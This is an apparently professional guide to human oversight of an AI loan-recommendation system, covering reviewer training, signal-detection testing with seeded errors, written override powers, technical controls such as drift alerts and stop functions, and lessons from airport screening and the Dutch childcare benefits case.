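Teaching supervisors about the particular system should take about a day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accurate expectations of a system's performance as a possible remedy for automation bias. An average error rate is not accurate enough, because error rates can differ widely between groups of applicants. Suppose 200 of the lender's 2,000 monthly referrals come from self-employed applicants, and 40 of the 100 wrong recommendations are among them. The system is then wrong in 20% of self-employed cases but only about 3% of the rest (60 of 1,800). A reviewer who knows this can spend more time on the self-employed without becoming suspicious of every recommendation. The performance analyst should supply these figures and update them whenever the model changes.

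Trainees should spend most of their training time practicing on files with known answers, because they would see errors less often in live work. At an error rate of 5%, a trainee would have to review 400 live files to see 20 wrong recommendations, which takes 80 hours at 12 minutes per file. If a third of the practice files contain an error, she sees 20 in 60 files. Reviewing those takes 12 hours, plus five hours for feedback at five minutes per file.

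The lender can take these files from past overrides, but those contain only errors that somebody noticed, and so probably too many easy ones. The random checks of automatic decisions can supply others. For the hardest kinds of error, such as a breach of an obscure rule in the credit policy, an experienced loan officer may have to alter an old file. The set should include wrong approvals, wrong refusals and missing warnings, and at least two experienced officers should agree on each answer. It needs correct recommendations just as much, because trainees also need to hear when they have overturned one.

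Practicing on a set in which a third of the recommendations are wrong could lead trainees to expect too many errors, so they should then move on to a second set with the real error rate of 5%. This precaution is based on the gap between the two rates, and none of these experiments tested it.

### A reviewer's first month

The plan below is for an experienced loan officer who is new to the system. It takes 80 of her roughly 110 productive hours and leaves the rest for questions, slow files and watching colleagues work.

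| Week | What she does | Hours | Evidence that it helps catch errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attends a session on general AI literacy | 2 | No direct evidence for the course as a whole; one flight-simulator study supports teaching about automation bias |
| 1 | Decides 40 closed files without a recommendation and discusses each one | 13 | Indirect: senior residents resisted wrong advice better, but they differed in more than training |
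| 2 | Learns how this system reads files, where it fails and how often | 6 | Indirect: information about errors led to more checking in Kupfer and colleagues' experiment |
| 2 | Reviews 60 closed files, 20 with wrong recommendations, with feedback after each | 17 | Direct, but from students in a simulator over a few hours |
| 3 | Reviews 100 closed files, five with wrong recommendations, and notes her own view first; feedback at the end of each day | 22 | Some experiments support forming a view first; no direct evidence for the realistic error rate |
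| 4 | Decides 100 live files, each of which a colleague checks before the decision goes out | 20 | No direct evidence |

The order matters more than the exact hours. She works without recommendations in the first week so that she knows the credit policy well enough to disagree with the system later. Reichenbach and colleagues took the same approach by admitting only students who could diagnose faults by hand. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, propose a similar sequence for medical education: students would first learn how diseases work, then criticise AI answers with planted flaws, and later state their own reasoning before they see the AI's. These recommendations come from a literature review that did not test them.

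The case for supervised live work in the fourth week is based on two studies of medical students, compared in the editorial *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026). In one, 372 senior students used AI on hospital rotations under experienced doctors for a year. Those who engaged with it more later reported better AI literacy, which in turn was associated with higher ratings of their own critical thinking. In the other, 111 less advanced students answered exam questions without supervision. Plausible but wrong explanations from a language model made them less accurate than students without AI, and they tended to be confident whether they were right or wrong. Ong and colleagues think supervision may explain the contrast, but the studies also differed in their students, tasks and measures. The colleague's check is still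 worth having because it protects applicants while the new reviewer is learning.

At the end of the month, the lender should test her on files she has not seen, and it will need to repeat such tests because skills fade. Discussions of whether the credit policy is fair, such as the moral exercises, can wait until she knows the policy well.

Training also takes time from the rest of the team. If the new reviewer replaces someone who has left, the other five can supply about 468 of the 500 hours the desk needs that month, and she covers another 20 with her live files. Her colleagues spend about eight hours checking those files, at five minutes each, which leaves the team 20 hours short. Preparing the practice files and giving feedback on them adds to the shortfall, so the lender should try to hire her a month before her predecessor leaves.

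## Testing supervisors and keeping their skills up

A training record shows only that a reviewer attended the course. To learn whether she catches errors, the lender has to give her recommendations it already knows to be right or wrong, and count how often she accepts the right ones and overrides the wrong ones. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast such tests with checklists. An auditor can quickly tick a box for "adequate training", but trained reviewers may still miss errors. A test shows whether they detect and override wrong outputs, but it costs more, requires people who can design experiments, and may need repeating whenever the system or the staff change. They suggest, as one solution, adding a test where the checklist leaves doubt. The lender should test all six reviewers, because 2,000 decisions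 a month depend on them.

### Sensitivity and caution

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes analysing error detection with signal detection theory, which describes how people make decisions from uncertain evidence. Every referred file gives the reviewer some evidence that the recommendation is wrong, such as an odd payslip or a debt that appears twice. Wrong recommendations usually produce more of this evidence than correct ones, but not always. The reviewer overrides a recommendation when the evidence passes her own threshold. Her results therefore depend on how well she can tell wrong recommendations from correct ones (her sensitivity) and how much evidence she requires before overriding (her response bias).

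The measure of sensitivity is d′, pronounced "d-prime". With h for the hit rate and f for the false-override rate:

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

The function z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the middle of the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. In spreadsheets, the function is NORM.S.INV. A reviewer with a hit rate of 60% and a false-override rate of 5% has a d′ of 0.25 − (−1.64), or about 1.9. A reviewer who overrides wrong and correct recommendations equally often has a d′ of 0, however many errors she catches. Response bias is measured by c = −[z(h) + z(f)] ÷ 2, which is higher for reviewers who demand more evidence before overriding.

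The percentage of correct answers doesn't separate how well people can tell cases apart from how readily they say "yes". Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the example of two people who score 84% and 74% on a memory test. Both have a d′ of 2.0, which means they remember equally well, but the one with the lower score says "yes" too readily.

The design of the screen can also move the threshold. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether sets of 16 words contained a theme. Some worked alone, and others had various kinds of help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly, but people who saw the AI's recommendation needed less evidence to accept a theme. Those who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their knowledge had no effect on the threshold.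 Although judging word sets is very different from reviewing loan files, a new screen could change the lender's mix of wrong approvals and wrong refusals without changing overall accuracy. The lender should therefore repeat its tests after a redesign.

Signal detection can cover unfair recommendations too, once the lender has chosen a standard of fairness.

### When review does more harm than good

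Let p be the share of recommendations that are wrong. Reviewers remove errors at the rate h·p and introduce new ones at the rate f·(1 − p). If all errors are equally costly, review reduces them only if

h·p > f·(1 − p)

At the lender p is 5%, so f must be less than one nineteenth of h. If the team's hit rate (h) is 60%, its false-override rate (f) must stay below about 3.2%, or 60 of the 1,900 correct recommendations. If f is 5% instead, the team catches 60 of the 100 errors but overturns 95 correct recommendations, and the number of wrong decisions rises from 100 to 135. The lender would do better to accept everything the system recommends. The team's figures would still look respectable, because it leaves 95% of correct recommendations alone. But it would not meet the EDPS's definition of effective oversight, which requires a tangible, positive impact on outcomes.

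The table shows how the results depend on both sensitivity and caution:

| Hit rate | False-override rate | d′ | Wrong decisions a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | No review | – | 100 |
| 60% | 5% | 1.9 | 135 |
| 33% | 1% | 1.9 | 86 |
| 27% | 0.6% | 1.9 | 84 |
| 60% | 2% | 2.3 | 78 |
| 70% | 0.7% | 3.0 | 43 |

A team with a d′ of 1.9 can produce 135 wrong decisions or 84, depending only on how much evidence it demands. At its best threshold it catches 27% of the errors, so a manager who insisted on a hit rate of 60% would make the results worse. Telling these reviewers about their false overrides could correct their threshold. Getting far below 84 wrong decisions takes higher sensitivity, which means better training, more time or better documents. These figures assume the simplest version of the theory, in which the evidence follows two normal curves of equal width. Wixted notes that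 real data often depart from this assumption, so the lender should treat the figures as a guide.

The limit also depends on the system's error rate. If the vendor improves the model and only 2% of recommendations are wrong, a team with a hit rate of 60% and a false-override rate of 2% catches 24 of 40 errors but wrongly overturns 39 correct recommendations, so a team that used to reduce the lender's errors now adds to them. In self-employed cases, the system is wrong 20% of the time, and a team with the same hit rate could overturn up to 15% of correct recommendations before it did net harm. For everyone else the limit is about 2%. Reviewers should therefore require less evidence to override a recommendation when the applicant is self-employed.

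Errors are rarely equally costly. If m is the cost of leaving a wrong recommendation in place and k the cost of overturning a correct one, the condition becomes

h·p·m > f·(1 − p)·k

Suppose the lender, counting the harm to applicants as well as to itself, decides that a wrongly granted loan is three times as bad as a wrong refusal. When the system recommends approval, a missed error means a bad loan and a false override means a wrong refusal, so m is three times k and the limit on false overrides rises to about 9.5%. When the system recommends refusal, k is three times m and the limit drops to about 1.1%. Both figures assume the same 5% error rate and 60% hit rate. The lender should calculate its rates separately for approvals and refusals. The accountable manager should set the ratio of costs, because it depends on judgments about harm to people as much as about money.

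Breaking even is too low a pass mark. At a hit rate of 60% and a false-override rate of 2%, the team spends 400 hours a month to avoid 22 wrong decisions, or about 18 hours for each. A lender could reasonably set those two rates as its initial standard and raise the required hit rate as training improves.

### How many files a test needs

Suppose a reviewer catches 24 of 40 wrong recommendations in a test. Her hit rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 45% to 74%. The highest acceptable false-override rate for her would be only 2.4% at the bottom of that range and 3.9% at the top. If all six reviewers get the same result, the team's interval narrows to about 54% to 66%. The lender can therefore judge the team's performance much sooner than any one reviewer's.

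Testing her false-override rate takes even more files. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 3.2%, she would have to review about 95 correct recommendations without overturning any. A rate of zero has no z value, so Wixted's correction replaces it with half an error divided by the number of files. Here that gives a rate of 0.5% and a d′ of 2.8.

Together that makes 135 files, which take 27 hours to review at 12 minutes each. Few lenders will take a reviewer away from her job for that long more than once. The alternative is to spread the test over her ordinary work.

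### Planting errors in the live queue

A seeded error is a case with a known wrong output that the lender places in a reviewer's queue. It tests her on a normal day, with the usual interruptions, instead of in an exam. At the lender the procedure could look like this:

1. **Build a complete file.** An experienced officer takes a closed application, changes the name and other identifying details, and makes the recommendation wrong in a way that the system really fails. If she changes the salary, she also has to change the bank deposits that should match it.
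2. **Fix the answer.** Two officers agree on it, as they do for practice files. *How Do You Grade the Graders?*, from the medical AI company Qure.ai, explains why the company freezes a copy of the answer when a test case enters someone's batch: experts keep editing their work, and a later correction shouldn't silently change an old score.
3. **Keep it away from real people.** The software carries a mark that the reviewer can't see. It blocks letters, payments and credit-bureau searches, and keeps the file out of the lender's statistics. Nobody should plant an error in a live application, because a reviewer who missed it would harm the applicant.
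4. **Mix it in.** Sixty seeded files a month, or 3% of the referrals, give each reviewer ten. They take 12 hours of the team's time, and each reviewer reaches 40 in four months.
5. **Give feedback.** As soon as she has decided, the screen tells her that the file was a test, what was wrong and where she could have seen it.

The lender can have a second officer check every live override before the decision goes out. The check measures false overrides, which seeded errors alone cannot do, and also protects applicants. At a hit rate of 60% and a false-override rate of 2%, the officer would check only 98 overrides a month, which would take about eight hours at five minutes each.

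Reviewers should know that the tests exist and how the lender uses the scores. If management bases bonuses on the scores, reviewers have a reason to warn one another when they recognise a test file.

### What airports have found

Airports have the longest experience with this method, which they call threat image projection. The X-ray machine adds a recorded image of a bomb, gun or knife to the picture of a passenger's bag. When the screener presses a button to report it, the machine immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. If it was, she inspects the bag again without the added image. Airports typically do this with 1% to 4% of bags. The EU requires extra training for screeners whose hit rate falls below a threshold.

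In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more fictional threats also found more real items. A hit rate one standard deviation higher on the fictional threats went with nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners found 79% of the real items, a smaller share than of the fictional ones. The lender can use seeded errors to compare reviewers or follow them over time, but reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of real errors than of seeded ones.

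It took many fictional threats to score an individual screener reliably. After about 100, 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 80% before a score has consequences for an individual, and reaching that took 214 threats on average. At ten seeded files a month, the lender would need almost two years. Its reviewers may differ more than screeners do, which would shorten the wait, but in the first year the lender should use individual scores for coaching, not dismissals.

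Once the average hit rate approached 90%, the test scores no longer separated good screeners from very good ones. The screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have recognised the pictures, even though the airport replaced at least a tenth of the pictures every year. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easy pictures first. A lender with only six reviewers, who talk to each other, should retire a test file soon after its first use.

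Artificial-looking cases are another weakness. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), 83 professional screeners searched images from an airport's system. About one in six of the planted threats looked out of place, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Threats that lined up badly were easier to find, but the effect was small. Without that clue, the airport's screeners would have missed 12.8% of the planted threats instead of 11.7%. Unrealistic images were much rarer in packed bags than among loose items in a tray. A thick loan file may similarly hide an alteration better than a thin one, though the officer also has more documents to keep consistent.

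The airport data also don't include a measure of false alarms. The system counted bags that screeners rejected, but many of those contained oversized liquids or laptops that passengers had failed to take out, so nobody could calculate d′. Another version, used at some airports, shows complete recorded images between the real ones. Those images can include harmless bags, so they make it possible to measure false alarms. The lender's procedure resembles this version, and adding a few seeded files with correct recommendations would be easy.

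Airports also run covert tests, partly because these cover the rest of the checkpoint, such as bag searches. The lender could similarly submit a fictitious application through its website. This would show whether the system refers the case and whether the documents reach the reviewer.

### What content moderators do differently

Online platforms use the same idea to check their moderators. *Content Moderation Quality Assurance*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association, describes sending posts with known answers through the normal review process. A test post must look exactly like a new one, which is difficult when moderators also look at the user's history or when the post concerns a danger that has since passed. Loan files age in the same way, so an officer who reuses last year's application as a test has to update every date. The guide reports no results, so the airport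 studies remain the better evidence that seeded tests predict real performance.

Pinterest tests its moderators outside the live queue. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes a "golden set" of posts labelled by specialists, which the company uses to score both people and language models. In its tests on adult content, language models did about as well as a single non-expert moderator but worse than the specialists. Pinterest records which version of its policy each label follows, so that a rule change doesn't make a right answer wrong without anyone noticing.

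Tian and colleagues measure both how often moderators are right and how much they agree with one another. Moderators who agree with one another but not with the specialists probably share a misunderstanding, and the company can retrain them all on that point. If they disagree among themselves, the policy may be unclear or the training may have failed. The lender can run a small version of this check by giving the same 20 files to all six reviewers once or twice a year. If three count a one-off bonus as income and three don't, the lender should rewrite the rule before blaming any of the reviewers.

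### Whether supervisors lose their skills

A reviewer who passes a supervision test in her first year may not pass it in her fifth. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026), an opinion article, argues that people stay competent to oversee AI through practice, and that AI now does the work that gave them that practice. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it.

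In a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as they look. A 2025 study compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without this help before and after their clinics began to use AI routinely. According to Sánchez, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. One would expect this result if the doctors had come to rely on the AI to direct their attention.

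The finding may have other explanations, because the study compared two periods and did not assign doctors or patients at random. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. If clinics tended to use AI for certain patients, those who went without it would also differ from the earlier group. Sánchez treats the finding as a signal that needs testing and does not consider the size or duration of such effects established. Although his database searches ran until August 2026, his case for lost skill still rests on this one study.

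Better evidence shows that doctors find more while the AI is running. In a randomised trial with 685 patients, it raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. So even if doctors' skills fade, patients may be better off overall as long as the AI works. That is less reassuring for supervisors, whose job is to notice when the AI fails.

Newer work adds little. Grosser, Sauerbach and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy*, interviewed seven German hospital doctors who had used an AI adviser for antibiotics. Some expected AI to erode doctors' skills or make them over-reliant on it, but the interviews did not test skills. In Benk and Miller's word puzzles, all groups became better at telling real themes from false ones with practice, and people who explored the evidence without seeing a recommendation improved most. This is only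 a small hint, because there were just 20 puzzles and the groups did not differ significantly overall.

### Ways of keeping skills up

None of these studies compares remedies for lost skill, so the lender has to choose by cost and by how closely each one resembles the work:

| Remedy | What the lender does | Cost to the team | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work without the system | Hides the recommendation on 200 referrals a month until the reviewer has decided | 10 hours a month, if such a file takes 15 minutes instead of 12 | A second officer must look at each disagreement |
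| Simulation | Gives each reviewer ten practice files a month with rare or difficult errors, and feedback | 17 hours a month | Covers only the errors that somebody has thought of |
| Rotation | Sends each reviewer to a desk without a system for one month a year | About 47 hours a month to replace them | Requires a desk where people still decide alone |

Hiding the system's recommendation is the best place to start, because the reviewer practises lending decisions on real, current files and the lender can measure the results. Sánchez recommends directly measuring doctors' performance with and without AI, and the lender could do the same with its reviewers. It could then tell whether people and system together do better than either alone, which is the most demanding of the three forms of effective oversight that Gaube and colleagues distinguish. If reviewers' unassisted results get worse from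 year to year while the files stay similar, their skills are probably fading.

Simulation is more useful for errors that a reviewer might otherwise see only once a year. The rising hit rates at Buser's airport are consistent with the idea that constant practice with feedback maintains people's skills, although familiarity with the pictures could also explain them.

Changing tasks during the day, as airport screeners do, may reduce tiredness, but it won't preserve a skill that none of the tasks uses. A reviewer needs to spend weeks deciding loans herself to keep her skill at it.

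The seeded files, the checks of overrides, the hidden recommendations and the practice files together take about 47 hours a month. The six reviewers have 61 hours to spare in a normal month, so the lender can run all four but can't add rotation unless it hires.

### Where the next reviewers will come from

Newcomers may never acquire the judgment that experienced reviewers may lose. Accounting firms already worry about this. According to the Thomson Reuters Institute's *How accountants learn judgment in the age of AI*, junior accountants have traditionally learned professional judgment "by osmosis", through a kind of apprenticeship, and AI is changing the work they learned from. The institute recommends replacing this informal learning with deliberate training in simulations.

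The lender has the same problem. Its current reviewers learned lending by deciding thousands of ordinary applications, and the system now decides 18,000 of those a month. The training plan for new reviewers is designed for experienced loan officers, but in ten years there may be none to hire. Simulation can replace part of that experience, and trainees find out at once whether they were right. It is less suited to teaching them how to question an applicant about a gap in her income.

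The lender could therefore keep some ordinary applications for people to decide. If two trainees each decide 100 applications a month that the system would otherwise have handled, at 30 minutes each, they need 100 hours a month between them, plus an experienced officer's time to check their decisions. Those 200 applications are only about 1% of the ones the system decides automatically. The lender should pick them at random, because a trainee who sees only unusual applications won't learn what a normal one looks like.

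## Giving supervisors authority, time and technical controls

A reviewer who catches errors in tests may still fail to stop them on the job if a manager has to approve her overrides or nobody answers her reports. Article 26(2) of the AI Act therefore requires authority and support as well as competence. The lender has to provide that authority and support through written powers, protected working time and functions in its software.

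### Written powers and a route for reports

The lender should write down who can do what without asking permission. It could divide the powers like this:

| Action | Who can take it alone | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Override one recommendation | Any case reviewer | A colleague of the same rank checks the file before the decision goes out |
| Send one type of application to people | Performance analyst | She tells the accountable manager the same day |
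| Suspend automatic refusals for a group | Performance analyst, or the compliance officer if the analyst hasn't acted within two working days | The group's applications wait for a person |
| Stop the whole system | Performance analyst, compliance officer or accountable manager | All new applications wait; the accountable manager informs the board |
| Restart the system | Accountable manager, in writing, once the analyst has shown that the fault is gone | The compliance officer decides which past applicants need a new decision |

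Stopping the system is deliberately easier than restarting it. A mistaken stop makes applicants wait, whereas a mistaken restart sends out more wrong decisions.

Supervisors' powers also have to cover disagreements about fairness. Laux and Ruschemeier note that supervisors have to protect fundamental rights as well as check accuracy, and ask whether supervisors are bound by the provider's interpretation of fairness. The lender should answer that question before a reviewer has to. For example, a reviewer who thinks the credit policy treats a seasonal worker unfairly could hold the file and refer the question to the compliance officer. The officer's answer would then apply to every similar applicant, whereas reviewers deciding on their own might reach different answers.

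Responses to reports of suspected patterns need deadlines. The analyst could have one working day to confirm receipt of a report and ten to answer it. If the analyst misses a deadline, the report goes to the compliance officer and then to the accountable manager. The reviewer should always see the answer, even if the pattern turned out to be chance. The reviewer also needs a way to bypass the accountable manager, such as a direct line to internal audit, in case the manager ignores the problem.

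### Whether professionals use their authority

People who can override a discriminatory system don't necessarily use that power to prevent discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the Joint Research Centre study that the EDPS cites.

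The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as applicants. The stand-in for work performance was how many sums each applicant could do in five minutes. The stand-in for repaying a loan was how much each chose to send back after receiving 100 units of experimental money, which then tripled. The researchers used the results to train AI models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out both.

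Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times and earned money according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair AI and 477 had advice from a generic one. The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic AI as often as the fair one. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, though most would have earned more by always following the advice. The advice still changed who got the jobs and loans. Professionals who decided alone favoured women, those with the fair AI showed no such preference, and those with the generic AI favoured men. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality. The professionals' own preferences affected their choices as much with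 an AI as without one.

Overseers can therefore fail by following discriminatory advice or by overriding fair advice to suit their own preferences. Thirteen of the professionals took part in follow-up interviews and workshops. They thought they should represent their employer's perspective, showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

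The experiment did not involve an employer, so the finding about organisational norms depends on those 13 volunteers. The "fair" models may also have been less fair than their name suggests, because they used income, which can partly reveal gender. Still, if supervisors follow their organisation's norms, telling them to use their own judgment is not enough. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the study, recommends clear guidelines on overriding, and data for decision-makers on their own possible biases.

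The lender's guideline could state that an override that correctly applies the credit policy is right even if the lender loses a profitable loan. The analyst should also compare override rates between groups of applicants. If reviewers overturn 6% of refusals for one group and 2% for another with similar files, the overrides may be introducing discrimination that the system didn't have. With only about 98 overrides a month, she will need at least half a year of data.

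### Protecting time from targets

The lender has set aside 12 minutes for each referral, but a manager with a long queue can shorten that time with one email asking for more decisions a day. A reviewer who spends six hours a day on files can decide 30 at 12 minutes each. If her manager asks for 50, she has about seven minutes for each.

The lender's written policy should therefore make the accountable manager responsible for the queue. The manager can add reviewers, make applicants wait, or approve fewer referrals and record the expected increase in errors. Reviewers' pay and appraisals shouldn't depend on how many files they finish. The lender can still log the time spent on each file, because accepting a thick file in 30 seconds is a warning sign.

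Screen design can also put pressure on reviewers. If accepting takes one click and overriding requires a written explanation, a busy reviewer has a reason to accept, much like the participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment. Asking for a one-line reason for either choice removes most of the difference in effort.

### Operating staff, risk staff and internal audit

The accountable manager needs the system to process applications, so she shouldn't be the only judge of whether it works. Many companies separate these roles with the "three lines" model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors promotes. The first line does the work and manages its risks. In the second line, specialists monitor those risks and challenge the first line. The third line, internal audit, checks both and reports to the board.

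The lender's reviewers, its accountable manager and the engineers who maintain the model belong to the first line. The performance analyst and the compliance officer belong to the second, and should report to the head of risk instead of the accountable manager. When the analyst finds a fault, she should have the engineers correct it, because if she rewrote the model herself, she would later be checking her own work.

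An internal auditor could sample 30 of the reports that reviewers made during the year and check how many were answered on time. She could also ask the analyst to demonstrate stopping the system. But she shouldn't help write the referral rules, because she would then have to audit her own work.

Each line may leave a problem to another, as in the hiring example from Gaube and colleagues. The deadlines in the table of powers are meant to prevent this. A small lender may be unable to fill all three lines. It can hire an outside firm for internal audit, but it should at least make sure that someone besides the person who built the model monitors it.

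Internal audit usually reports to the board's audit committee, a group of directors who oversee financial reporting and the company's auditors. Many of these committees are not yet ready to judge AI. In September 2026 Deloitte and the Center for Audit Quality, which represents American audit firms, published the *Audit Committee Practices Report, 5th edition*, based on a survey with close to 250 responses from committee chairs and members. In the survey, 82% described their oversight of AI governance as "emerging or limited", and 70% said technology, including AI, was the skill their committee most needed to become more effective.

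These are committee members' ratings of themselves, and they concern AI governance in general. Auditors have a similar impression, though they also sell help with the problem. In Corporate Board Member's *What Audit Partners Are Seeing On AI*, 57% of audit partners named AI governance as one of the biggest challenges for audit committees, ahead of cybersecurity at 51%. Recruitment may not close the gap soon. In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey*, 81% of US directors said fitting the board's culture was very important in a new member, while 27% said the same of specialised expertise in fields such as AI.

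The lender's internal auditor should therefore report in terms that any director can question. The auditor might write, "The system made 100 wrong recommendations last month. Reviewers caught 60 of them but also overturned 38 correct ones, so 78 decisions were wrong." A director who knows nothing about machine learning can then ask why all that checking reduced the number of errors by only 22.

### What Spain's guideline recommends

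What reviewers and analysts can do also depends on the software. In December 2025, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, published a guideline on human oversight. It developed the guideline with companies in the country's regulatory sandbox, a pilot for trying out the AI Act. AESIA's *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025) isn't legally binding, and AESIA planned to revise it after the EU amended the Act.

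AESIA distinguishes between a human "in the loop", who intervenes in every action, and a human "on the loop", who can reverse automatic actions afterwards. It usually recommends the first for high-risk systems, even when there are many cases. In one of its examples, a system proposes how much aid a family should receive, and an official has to validate each amount. The lender follows this advice for its 2,000 referrals but not for its 18,000 automatic decisions. Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't rule out this arrangement, so the lender can keep it but should record why it considers the risk acceptable.

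In AESIA's division of work, the client organisation chooses how much autonomy the system has, and the provider builds the mechanisms this choice requires. The lender should therefore list the controls it needs before signing a vendor contract.

AESIA also recommends a "forced error" mode, in which the system produces wrong outputs to test whether people notice. It restricts this mode to test environments because it could cause a real error in live operation. The lender's seeded errors appear in the live queue, which goes further than AESIA advises. A lender that can't guarantee that these files won't affect real applicants should use practice files instead.

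### Seven technical controls

AESIA advises that logs record both the action the system proposed or carried out and the action the responsible person finally took. The lender can then count overrides, compare them between groups and reconstruct a decision when an applicant complains. This takes someone who can query a database and knows what a normal month looks like. Logs are little use if nobody reads them or if they leave out what the reviewer saw. They should include when each document arrived and when the reviewer opened it, so that an auditor can tell, for example, whether a payslip arrived after the decision.

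A model can slowly become less accurate as wages, jobs or applicants change. Drift alerts warn the analyst when some measure leaves its usual range. Suppose the system normally refuses 20% of the 18,000 applications it decides alone. Chance moves that rate by about 0.3 percentage points from month to month (one standard deviation), so the analyst sets the alert three standard deviations above the normal rate, at 20.9%. If the refusal rate for the 400 seasonal workers among the applicants then doubles to 40%, the system refuses 80 more of them, but the overall rate rises only to 20.4% and the alert doesn't sound. A separate alert for seasonal workers, set in the same way, would sound at 26% and catch the change.

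The analyst needs to know enough statistics to set these limits, and enough about lending to tell whether the model or the applicants have changed. A drift alert can't detect a fault that was there from the beginning. If the system has always undervalued seasonal earnings, the refusal rate will be wrong but stable.

An uncertainty flag marks a recommendation that the system rates as doubtful. Suppose it flags 300 of the 2,000 referrals, and 50 of the 100 wrong recommendations are among them. One flagged file in six is then wrong, compared with about 3% of the others. Reviewers could spend 20 minutes on each flagged file and nearly 11 on each of the rest without working longer overall. They need to know what the flag measures and to keep checking files that don't have one. Flags miss errors when the system assigns high confidence to a wrong recommendation. For example, if it reads an applicant's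 yearly salary as monthly, it overstates their income twelvefold and may recommend approval without a flag. A missing flag can also mislead reviewers, as it misled the British breast-screening readers.

Referral rules decide which applications a person sees. They work well for known weaknesses. If the system misjudges seasonal workers, for example, a rule can send all their applications to a reviewer. The analyst who writes the rules has to know where the system fails and how many referrals each rule will add. The seasonal-worker rule would raise monthly referrals from 2,000 to 2,400, but the six reviewers have time for only about 2,300. A rule also misses cases the system doesn't recognise, for instance when an applicant has entered her summer job as permanent employment. Someone can also quietly narrow a rule to shorten the queue, so every change should need the analyst's approval and appear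 in the log.

The software can also hide the recommendation until the reviewer has recorded her own judgment, which makes it harder to follow the advice without thinking. If she chose "refuse", then saw a recommendation to approve and switched, the analyst can see from the log that the advice changed her mind. If a later check finds that she was right the first time, the analyst knows that the advice did harm. Reviewers need to be able to decide a file without the recommendation. Hiding it for all 2,000 referrals would take about 100 extra hours a month, so the lender may prefer to do so only for the 200 it already uses to maintain reviewers' skills. The control fails if reviewers enter an arbitrary judgment just to unlock the recommendation, which the time stamps should reveal. It also fails if the screen hints at the recommendation, for example with the label "referred because of low income".

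Dual sign-off requires two people to agree, as the AI Act demands for some biometric matches. It sounds like a simple way to catch more errors, but the result depends on what the second person has to approve. The table assumes that each reviewer has a hit rate of 60% and a false-override rate of 2%, and that their mistakes are independent:

| Arrangement | Wrong decisions a month | Extra readings of a file |
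|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 78 | 0 |
| Two people read every file, and either can override | 91 | 2,000 |
| A second person reads only the overrides, and both must agree to them | 65 | 98 |
| The same, but a third person settles disagreements | 51 | About 160 |

Reading every file twice takes the most work and gives the worst result, because the second reviewer overturns correct recommendations as well as wrong ones. Having a colleague check only the overrides is much better. Reviewers also need that colleague to have any authority over the system, because without her its recommendation would stand in every disagreement, whatever the reviewer's own judgment.

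Results in practice will be worse than the table shows, because an error that is hard for one reviewer to spot is usually hard for the next, and people may defer to a colleague who has already signed. The second reviewer needs the same lending skills as the first and should read the documents before seeing the first reviewer's reasons. If one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, the lender can require a second signature only for decisions that risk the worse kind.

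Stop functions are for faults that affect many people at once. AESIA recommends a way to deactivate any high-risk system immediately and a plan for keeping the business running. Many organisations would struggle to stop a system that quickly. According to Deloitte's *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey* (2026), most would need several business days or longer to pause their use of AI if it cost more than they had approved. The survey concerned costs, not faulty decisions, but a similar delay of three working days at the lender would let through about 2,500 more automatic decisions.

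Whoever stops the system has to judge when the evidence is strong enough and how much to stop. The lender should give that person options short of a complete shutdown, such as suspending refusals for one group or returning to the previous version of the model. A stop can also fail if letters already in the queue still go out. The lender should rehearse a stop at least once a year and time how long it takes.

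### The Dutch childcare benefits case

The Dutch childcare benefits system had human reviewers, but the tax authorities still wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud. The state pays part of the cost of childcare, up to 96% for low-income families. It pays in advance and calculates the exact amount later, so parents may have to repay some of the money. From 2013 the tax authorities used a partly self-learning "risk classification model" to score applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how a high score led the authorities to suspend the parent's payments and have a civil servant review the file by hand.

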